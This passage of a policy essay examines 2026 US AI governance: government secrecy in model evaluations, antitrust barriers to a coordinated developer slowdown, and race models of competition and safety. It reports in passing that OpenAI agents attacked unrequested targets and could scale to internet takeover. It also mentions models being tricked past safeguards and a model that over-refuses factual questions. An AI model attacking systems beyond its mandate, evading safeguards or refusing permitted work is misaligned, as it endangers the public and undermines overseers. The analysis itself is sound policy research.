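Competition among suppliers gave the Pentagon more bargaining power. A second seller limits both the price the first can charge and the conditions it can attach. If Anthropic had been the only company with a suitable model, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to stop using it. The Pentagon might then have carried out its other threat and compelled Anthropic to cooperate. A monopolist can therefore make it harder for a determined government to override its safety rules, but it may not be able to prevent it.

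The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 0.3% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reportedly reached by July 2026. The company kept growing after it lost its military business. This supports the view that the Pentagon cannot discipline AI developers through its purchases alone, the way it can discipline a missile maker. The more dangerous threat, to Anthropic's suppliers and commercial customers, came from the government's authority over its own contractors.

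Amodei signed the White House accord four days after losing in court. Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, became a vice chair of the task force that sets deadlines for the company's safety controls. Other developers might reasonably conclude that a dispute with a government customer could affect how the government supervises them. Nobody can tell from one case how many safety rules they will quietly drop as a result, because rules that developers never propose cause no disputes to study.

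### What secrecy does to outside scrutiny

CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with developers keep many of the results confidential. Access is even narrower when an intelligence agency tests a model against secret information about foreign hackers, because the agency will normally classify the results. Only people with a security clearance who need the information for their work can then see them. That excludes nearly all academics, customers and journalists, and almost everyone at rival developers. It may even exclude the engineers who would have to fix any problems the tests found.

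The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer's own test results do not become secret merely because they are alarming. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is an exception, because it is secret from the moment someone creates it. President Obama's 2009 order on classification also forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. But outsiders can rarely tell whether officials are obeying this rule, because they would have to see the classified information to check.

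Secrecy also limits how employees can raise safety concerns. In September 2026 The New York Times used internal emails to report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models broke into outside systems. Duball notes that OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over one of those incidents, at the AI company Hugging Face. Employees who leaked emails about a classified test could go to prison. They can legally take their concerns to an agency's inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees, which can investigate but often cannot publish what they find. Inspectors general also have less job security than they used to, as Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025.

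Courts can see evidence that the public can't, but a company suing the government may not see it either. Under the 2018 law used against Anthropic, the government can show judges classified evidence in private. The company's lawyers then have to answer arguments they have not read. In other lawsuits, the government can claim that evidence is a state secret and refuse to produce it.

The case that established the state secrets privilege was about safety. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and three civilian engineers were among the dead. Their widows sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused, saying the report would reveal military secrets, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. The families did not learn that a missed repair might have caused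 the crash until 2000, when the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report. It described an engine fire in an aircraft that lacked heat shields the Air Force had ordered installed, and it contained little about the secret equipment. A federal court later declined to reopen the case, reasoning that even ordinary details of the flight might have been useful to an enemy.

An AI developer and a security agency could both prefer secrecy, the developer to avoid bad publicity and the agency to avoid questions about why it had bought the model. At their December meeting, the task force and the six companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They may well be right, but the public is relying on officials and companies that share an interest in reassuring it.

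### What security agencies can do that civilians cannot

Some secrecy protects people, because a full account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack would also help an attacker. A civilian evaluator without access to secrets may not know which questions to ask. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because publishing much of the knowledge a tester would need is illegal.

Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, to solve this problem. The agency's experts tested Claude and helped Anthropic build an automatic filter that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In early tests the filter was right 96% of the time. Anthropic could not have judged the dangerous conversations as well by itself. It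 reported the result publicly without revealing nuclear secrets.

Intelligence agencies have a similar advantage in cybersecurity. They employ skilled hackers and know which foreign groups are attacking which systems, so they can judge whether a model would give those groups new capabilities. They can also move faster than a civilian agency that has to negotiate for access.

Security law has even let the government require safety reporting from AI developers when Congress had passed no AI safety law that would have allowed it. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But a later president can easily remove a check that depends on an executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

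An intelligence agency that tests AI models has a conflict of interest that a purely civilian tester does not. A model that finds unknown flaws in software endangers the public but is also valuable for spying, so an agency that discovers this ability may want to use it before anyone else learns of it. The Navy's reactor programme has an excellent safety record even though it is both customer and inspector. Unlike the Navy, however, an intelligence agency cannot keep a commercial product it distrusts off the market.

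A security agency with expertise in testing AI models could keep its methods classified and still publish which model it tested, which dangers it looked for and whether the model passed. In 1957, during the Cold War, Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission to be similarly open about reactor safety.

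## Requests to exempt AI safety agreements from antitrust law

No federal agency can order an American AI developer to slow down, and a developer that slows down alone mostly gives its lead to a competitor. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the leading developers agree to slow down together, and asked the government to relax antitrust law enough to allow it. Officials had often relaxed that law for companies they considered important to national security, but they were hostile to this request.

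### Why a joint slowdown is riskier than joint testing

Suppose three developers agree to delay stronger models they had each planned to release in March until September. Their customers wait six months for the better models, and none of the three loses business to the others in the meantime. A cartel that agrees to produce less has the same effect. Judges usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal per se, which means they don't ask why the companies made them. Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way. Even under the more flexible rule of reason, safety would be a weak defence, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar one from the National Society of Professional Engineers in 1978.

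A developer can lawfully stop by itself, since Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. But the line between acting alone and making an agreement is not always clear. OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. In an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to accept the help. The promise could then become an agreement between rivals to sell less.

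Felstead shows how the antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design, using a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and much larger if they all sign a contract to pause together. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That would be easier to defend than a joint contract, but one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product. Features that would make a pause reliable, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that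 an agreement existed.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists several, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging safety methods, and writing technical standards. None of these requires companies to sell less, so a judge would normally weigh their benefits against their harms. Six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

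Sharing still carries some risk. A developer that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the rival will sell next and roughly when, which could help the two avoid competing. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already released, and Felstead suggests this may have been because they feared antitrust officials. Sharing information about threats, such as a new way to trick models into ignoring their safeguards, reveals much less about future products.

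The cost of losing a lawsuit may deter companies from making safety agreements even if they would probably win. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times what they lost. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, their losses would be $240 million and the damages $720 million. Each company in an illegal agreement is liable for the whole sum.

### The call for a slowdown and the response

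Amodei's proposal had support inside the industry before he published it. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter that, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *How to pace the US frontier*, asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year.

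In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in the incident involving Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

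His plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging". Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that he said the government did not have to take part in the developers' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would not clearly cover an agreement to limit progress, which is the riskier part of his plan.

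Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably and publicly the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. He argued that regulations would keep newcomers out and so protect the established companies (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson stressed that this was his personal opinion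 and that Trump would set the government's AI policy.

Some people who want stricter rules for AI also opposed an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the bill to require model testing, said "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit on every developer would tend to preserve the leader's position, even if the leader proposed it sincerely.

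On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying U.S. subscribers to those services. They claim the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through Amodei's essay and the public replies to it, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies could itself be fatal.

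The subscribers have a difficult case. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just that rivals acted alike. An executive who endorses an idea on social media has not necessarily promised to carry it out. But an illegal agreement does not have to be secret or written down, and the subscribers can point to a public proposal and three favourable replies in one day. They would also have to show a loss, which would be hard unless the companies actually held back a model. Antitrust class actions often take years, so developers will probably have to decide before any ruling what they can say to one another.

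AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators directly for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is anything that keeps competitors away, so the administration was repeating Ferguson's objection. In October, Hanley and Rao (2026), two critics of monopoly power, called the request "a ruse" in their *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had what they considered real leadership.

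### Does security framing favour speed?

The government's response fits a pattern in which officials relax antitrust law for companies that promise to produce more, but not for companies that want to produce less. Amodei was asking for help with a plan that would delay the product. By contrast, in 1941, as the country rearmed, the attorney general promised not to prosecute companies for joint action that a defence agency had requested. In the 1950s oil companies got immunity because Europe needed oil. In July 2020 the Justice Department told six drug companies that it would not challenge a plan to share information about manufacturing antibody treatments for Covid-19.

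The officials' stated reasons are weak evidence that the administration favoured speed over both competition and coordination because it wants American developers to outpace China. Ferguson objected to barriers that protect established companies, and so did the administration when it spoke of moats. Hawley, Hanley and Rao opposed an exemption too, although they disagree with the administration about much else. The race with China probably made it easier to refuse an exemption, but a government with no interest in China might well have refused one too.

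Security arguments can also support a slowdown. The senators put their narrow exemption in a defence bill. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American developers would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less valuable technology to steal. That would work only if Chinese progress depends on American models, and nobody knows how much it does.

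The administration also accepts some coordination. Less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, it persuaded the five leading developers to sign the White House accord, which commits them to the same four layers of safety controls. None of these controls limits how fast a company can develop AI. This is better evidence that officials were protecting speed, because they accepted coordination on safety when it did not require a slowdown. A stronger test would be a request to cooperate on developing AI faster, for example by sharing data centres. If officials granted that after rejecting a slowdown, concern about competition would not explain their choices well.

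### Guidance and business review letters

No official can waive the Sherman Act on their own authority. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along. An official's promise not to sue doesn't prevent suits by others, which only Congress can block.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned project. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A ProMarket article recommended business review letters for a coalition of AI companies formed to defend against cyberattacks, to keep the coalition from becoming a cover for a cartel. Many companies that request these letters want to share business information or form a joint venture, so joint testing of AI models would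 be a fairly ordinary request.

A business review letter from the Justice Department offers limited protection. The department can change its position, and the letter does not stop state governments or private plaintiffs from suing. A letter might have reassured the four developers about action by the department, but the subscribers could still have sued them.

The two agencies could also replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson voted against withdrawing them, so he may support new ones even though he is suspicious of an exemption. In a comment to the agencies' 2026 inquiry, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, said that collaboration between AI companies can promote competition. It wanted the agencies to ask whether a project restricts output or suppresses innovation. Joint testing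 would usually meet this standard, but a joint slowdown probably would not.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prefer guidance to an exemption for companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked experts whether existing law can already handle such agreements or whether companies need an exemption or guidance. Of the seven anonymous respondents it quotes, four want guidance but no exemption, two reject an exemption without asking for guidance, and one would accept either. The Chamber does not say how many experts answered, so the poll is better evidence of their arguments than of how common each view is.

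One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another thought that technology would soon make a statute obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw their guidance. This expert also objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because companies could then use other social benefits as excuses too. A third preferred business review letters but wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies.

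These are good reasons for Congress to be cautious, but guidance would do little to reduce the risk of private lawsuits. That may not matter for joint testing, where the risk is already low. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The risk is much greater for a joint slowdown, and a sensible company would want more legal protection than an official's opinion provides.

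### Felstead's safe harbour

Felstead wants Congress to provide that protection through two existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act encourages companies to do research together. Judges must apply the rule of reason to projects that qualify, and plaintiffs who win can recover only their actual losses, which in the earlier example would reduce the damages from $720 million to $240 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability.

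Felstead's other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. He would extend it to frontier AI risks or write a similar law. This exemption would block private lawsuits over sharing safety information, but it would not permit a slowdown. Congress gave the 2015 act an expiry date and let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so companies could not rely on it permanently.

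Felstead opposes a general exemption, so he is closer to the Chamber's experts than to the companies that asked for broad protection. The main difficulty with his plan is who would decide whether a capability is dangerous enough to justify a pause. If the developers decided, they could claim to have found a danger whenever a delay suited them, such as when a newcomer was about to overtake them. An outside reviewer would need skilled staff and access to unreleased models. The government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation have some of both, but their duties also include protecting American companies from foreign regulation.

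### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets companies cooperate with government approval. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Companies can then make a "voluntary agreement" to help address the threat, which gives them a strong legal defence against federal and state antitrust suits.

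Congress attached several safeguards to this power in section 708 of the act:

- A federal official chairs the meetings at which companies draw up the agreement, and the government keeps a full transcript.
- Officials announce these meetings in advance and generally let interested outsiders attend, although they can close a meeting to protect secrets.
- The attorney general must consult the FTC's chairman and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.
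- The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.
- Companies lose their defence if they acted in order to break antitrust law.

In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to produce less. A model that could take over much of the internet might well count as a direct threat to national defence, and slowing its development might count as a way to deal with that threat. If both did, the act would give the developers more protection than a business review letter, without a new law.

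Amodei had said that the government would not need to take part in the developers' discussions, but under this act it would have to lead them. That would answer part of Karpf's objection to industry self-regulation. However, officials who want American AI to advance quickly would control the meetings and decide whether to renew the agreement. They could also weaken the safeguards in practice, as officials did for the oil companies in the 1950s.

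### Direct regulation

If Congress required developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that each obey a law are not conspiring. They can also lobby for the law together, which the Supreme Court has protected since 1961.

| Route | Who must approve it | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover a slowdown? |
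|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | None | Only if the department considers it lawful |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | None, but judges may find them persuasive | Probably not |
| Felstead's change to the research act | Congress | Lower damages and a fairer test | Yes |
| Felstead's information-sharing exemption | Congress | Strong, for sharing information | No |
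| Defense Production Act agreement | President and attorney general | A strong defence | Perhaps |
| Direct regulation | Congress | Strong, for doing what the law requires | Yes, without an agreement |

The heads of the leading developers had suggested different kinds of regulator in the summer. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an airliner. Hassabis preferred a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the government, that would start with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Hassabis's plan would leave the most room for rivals to influence one another's releases, so it would need the most protection from antitrust law.

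Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, also wants Congress to act. In October she called the technology industry's self-regulation "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). One of the Chamber's experts likewise rejected an exemption and recommended regulating frontier models before their release. People who distrust AI developers can therefore support a slowdown but oppose any agreement between the developers.

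Regulation does not resolve Ferguson's worry about newcomers. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that new rules would require. Rules that applied only to the most powerful models would spare small companies, but not a company trying to join the leaders. But a publicly accountable regulator would be less likely than a group of rivals to design the rules to keep that company out.

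By November, Amodei was focusing on legislation and on what Anthropic could do alone, neither of which requires an agreement between rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter article *AI* that Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit internally.

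Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to Parekh, which may improve the chances of such a law. But Trump can veto it, and its supporters have not agreed on what it should limit. It could restrict computing power, model releases, or the share of research that AI does by itself, and each limit would slow different companies by different amounts. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice, and that policymakers will later adopt a flawed version if its supporters do not work out the details now.

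## Does rivalry between AI developers weaken or support safety?

Developers' 2026 calls for a joint slowdown suggest that competition pushes each of them to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure in a simple mathematical model. If the model is right, losing a few competitors might make AI safer, and officials who favour national champions could be helping safety by accident. But fewer competitors would also mean less scrutiny from rivals and less choice for customers.

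### A model of the race

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

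A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which gives it an expected value of almost s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore undercut the leader if

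s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can choose any safety level up to D/e without giving the second team a reason to race, or full safety if D is at least e. With a lead (D) of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead but e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. A leader who chose 0.8 in the second case would lose the race, because the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win.

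Adding teams shrinks the best team's average lead over the second best. Armstrong and his colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to some maximum equally likely. If the maximum is 1, the best of n teams has an average capability of n/(n + 1) and the second best has (n − 1)/(n + 1), so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). The paper does not state this average, but it follows from the paper's formula for the distribution of leads. The last two columns below come from the paper's formula for total risk.

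| Teams | Average lead | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |

Two AI developers that are very hostile to each other are about as dangerous as five that are moderately hostile. So if treating AI as a contest between nations makes developers more hostile, it could cancel the benefit of having fewer of them.

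These percentages depend heavily on how much a team can gain by cutting corners, so they are not forecasts. With a maximum capability of 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the worst possible capability to the best. If capability matters five times as much, the risk with five very hostile teams falls from 83% to 39%.

Adding teams does not always increase the danger, either. If each team knows only its own capability, a capable team can be careful because it is probably ahead. With more teams, the winner is more likely to be capable. When e is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When the maximum is 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%. Armstrong and colleagues regard the drop in risk as an exception and recommend encouraging teams to merge.

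### What later models change

In this model, a team without rivals would choose full safety, since it loses nothing by being slow. A real monopolist might not, because it would bear only part of the harm it caused. The model also leaves out customers who value safety, courts that could make a developer pay damages, regulators, and the chance to learn from a competitor's failure. It doesn't distinguish foreign rivals from domestic ones. The teams choose only once, so none can respond to another's restraint.

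Later researchers have changed some of these assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a disaster in Armstrong's model hurts every team equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the careless teams bear the risk, and the distance to the goal also matters.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) adds liability and learning. In its model, two companies each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. Releasing first brings a larger market share but also shows the competitor whether the technology is safe. When the first-mover advantage is large, both companies may release too early. When the technology is more likely to be unsafe and testing reveals little, each may wait for the other to release first, even though they would earn more together if both released. If the technology is very likely to be unsafe, neither releases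 early.

The more alike the two products are, the more likely the companies are to release too early. Being first matters most if the competitor's product is also safe, and similar products tend to be safe or unsafe together. This is worrying for AI because developers use similar methods. The optimistic half of the model applies less well to a catastrophe, because Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does any more harm.

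They also show that a monopoly is not automatically safe. A monopolist chooses the right time to release only if its share of the harm matches its share of the benefits. If a developer's profit is a quarter of the total benefit, for example, the law should make it pay for a quarter of the total harm. A developer that received a larger share of the benefits than the share of the harm it paid for would release too early even without a competitor.

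*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the strongest recent support for having fewer developers. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread among more companies, a larger share goes into speed, and the danger rises. Above a certain number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

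That threshold also affects whether limits on computing power help. Giving each company more resources makes disaster less likely below the threshold, because the company can do more safety work, but more likely above it. The three economists therefore see merit in combining fewer competitors with more support for each, and in a public AI project that puts safety before speed.

In other models, competitors restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up, pause and resume AI development while safety research advances steadily. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, can happen only while the best AI model is ahead of the safety research. Suppose both companies' profits grow 20% a year if they race and 10% if they keep pace with safety research. If being ahead of the research carries a constant risk of disaster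 of more than 10% a year, both do better at the slower pace.

Each company wants to get ahead of the other, so the race can continue even when both would prefer to end it. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate risk, either behavior can sustain itself. Companies can hold back without a contract or any concern for the public, but each must estimate the risk correctly, and the paper covers only two companies.

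Rival companies also need to see what each other is doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops cannot start again. If each company sees immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster is certain. Distrust has a similar effect, because neither company stops if each thinks the other is too likely to be the kind that never stops.

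This seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues, who found the race safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. The results differ because Armstrong's teams act only once, so learning that a rival is close mostly makes them cut precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, but only if they can see that restraint. In their later paper, keeping new AI models hidden makes restraint harder because a company can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A government could have the same effect by making its developers keep their best models secret.

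*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified AI race played in a laboratory. Two players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A game lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who had gone further won a prize but risked a setback. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, so the game favoured it from the start. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who makes unsafe choices than of how often real developers make them.

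### What AI developers have done

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety-testing time for its models from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, and faster tests are not necessarily worse, but automated tests mostly check for dangers someone has already thought of.

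Some developers' safety policies also take competitors into account. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks weighed their own risks against rivals' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer.

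The reasoning is that if a dangerous model is already available, strict safeguards on a second one protect nobody. This can be right for a terrorist who needs only one model, but it is wrong for accidents, which increase with the number of users. If weak safeguards cause one serious accident per million users, a rival with a million users causes one accident, and a developer with 500 million users that copies the rival's safeguards causes 500. Williams and colleagues add that a developer can easily overestimate a competitor's model or miss some of its safeguards. They also worry that small increases in risk add up. If developers accept a 5% increase ten times, each time because it looks small next to what a rival has done, the total risk rises by 63%.

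Anthropic has changed its policy the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

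Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It said that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it had planned, and that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. A company has an interest in blaming its circumstances for a broken promise. Still, the remark about the political climate is some of the most direct evidence that a government's focus on winning can weaken a developer's own safety rules, even when no official asks for a change.

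The new policy follows similar logic to the racing model. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. Without that lead, it promises to match its competitors' safety, provided that every competitor with a highly capable model can also make a strong argument. A single competitor that cannot do so therefore releases Anthropic from the second promise. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases as well. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that nothing in the policy prevents the company from simply releasing a model.

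Rivalry has also spread good practices. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, a pattern it calls a "race to the top". Governments deserve some of the credit, because they asked developers for such policies at international summits in 2023 and 2024.

Developers now publish test reports with many of their models, so outsiders can compare developers. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns against the dangers of AI, made such a comparison, it found no public safety framework at three companies, all Chinese. It also noted that the safeguards in xAI's framework were not tied to the company's own risk threshold. A comparison like this can embarrass a developer only if others have done better. If a monopolist published the same report, outsiders could not tell whether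 its results were good, because they would have no other developer's results to compare them with.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, the clearest example of scrutiny by a competitor. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than it had expected to help simulated users plan serious crimes, but that OpenAI's o3 generally behaved better than Anthropic's own best model. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they gave fewer false answers but were also less helpful. It also found Claude models easier than o3 to trick into ignoring their safeguards.

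Each company published faults in the other's products and admitted some of its own, so there was no obvious sign that they had gone easy on each other. But the exchange was voluntary, and commercial rivalry can also lead a company to deny testers access. That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

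A large share of companies use several families of models, which shows that customers can switch easily, but few seem to do so because of safety tests. When OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in early 2026 after Anthropic had refused its terms, many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. They were reacting to a well-publicised political dispute. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. However, a developer can also attract customers by being known for its willingness to accept their terms. The Pentagon, for example, wanted fewer restrictions when it switched.

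None of this shows how a monopolist would have behaved. Even without competitors, developers might have shortened their tests to earn money sooner. There is no AI industry with a single developer to compare them with, so other industries offer better comparisons.

### Car inspections and hospitals

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet exhaust pollution limits, and the state restricts what they can charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, even after accounting for differences between the vehicles. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

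The researchers inferred leniency from the pass rates without observing any cheating, and some owners might have repaired their cars before the test. But their explanation is convincing, because a driver gains from passing and other people breathe most of the fumes. Garages that could not compete much on price competed by giving drivers the passes they wanted, which harmed the public.

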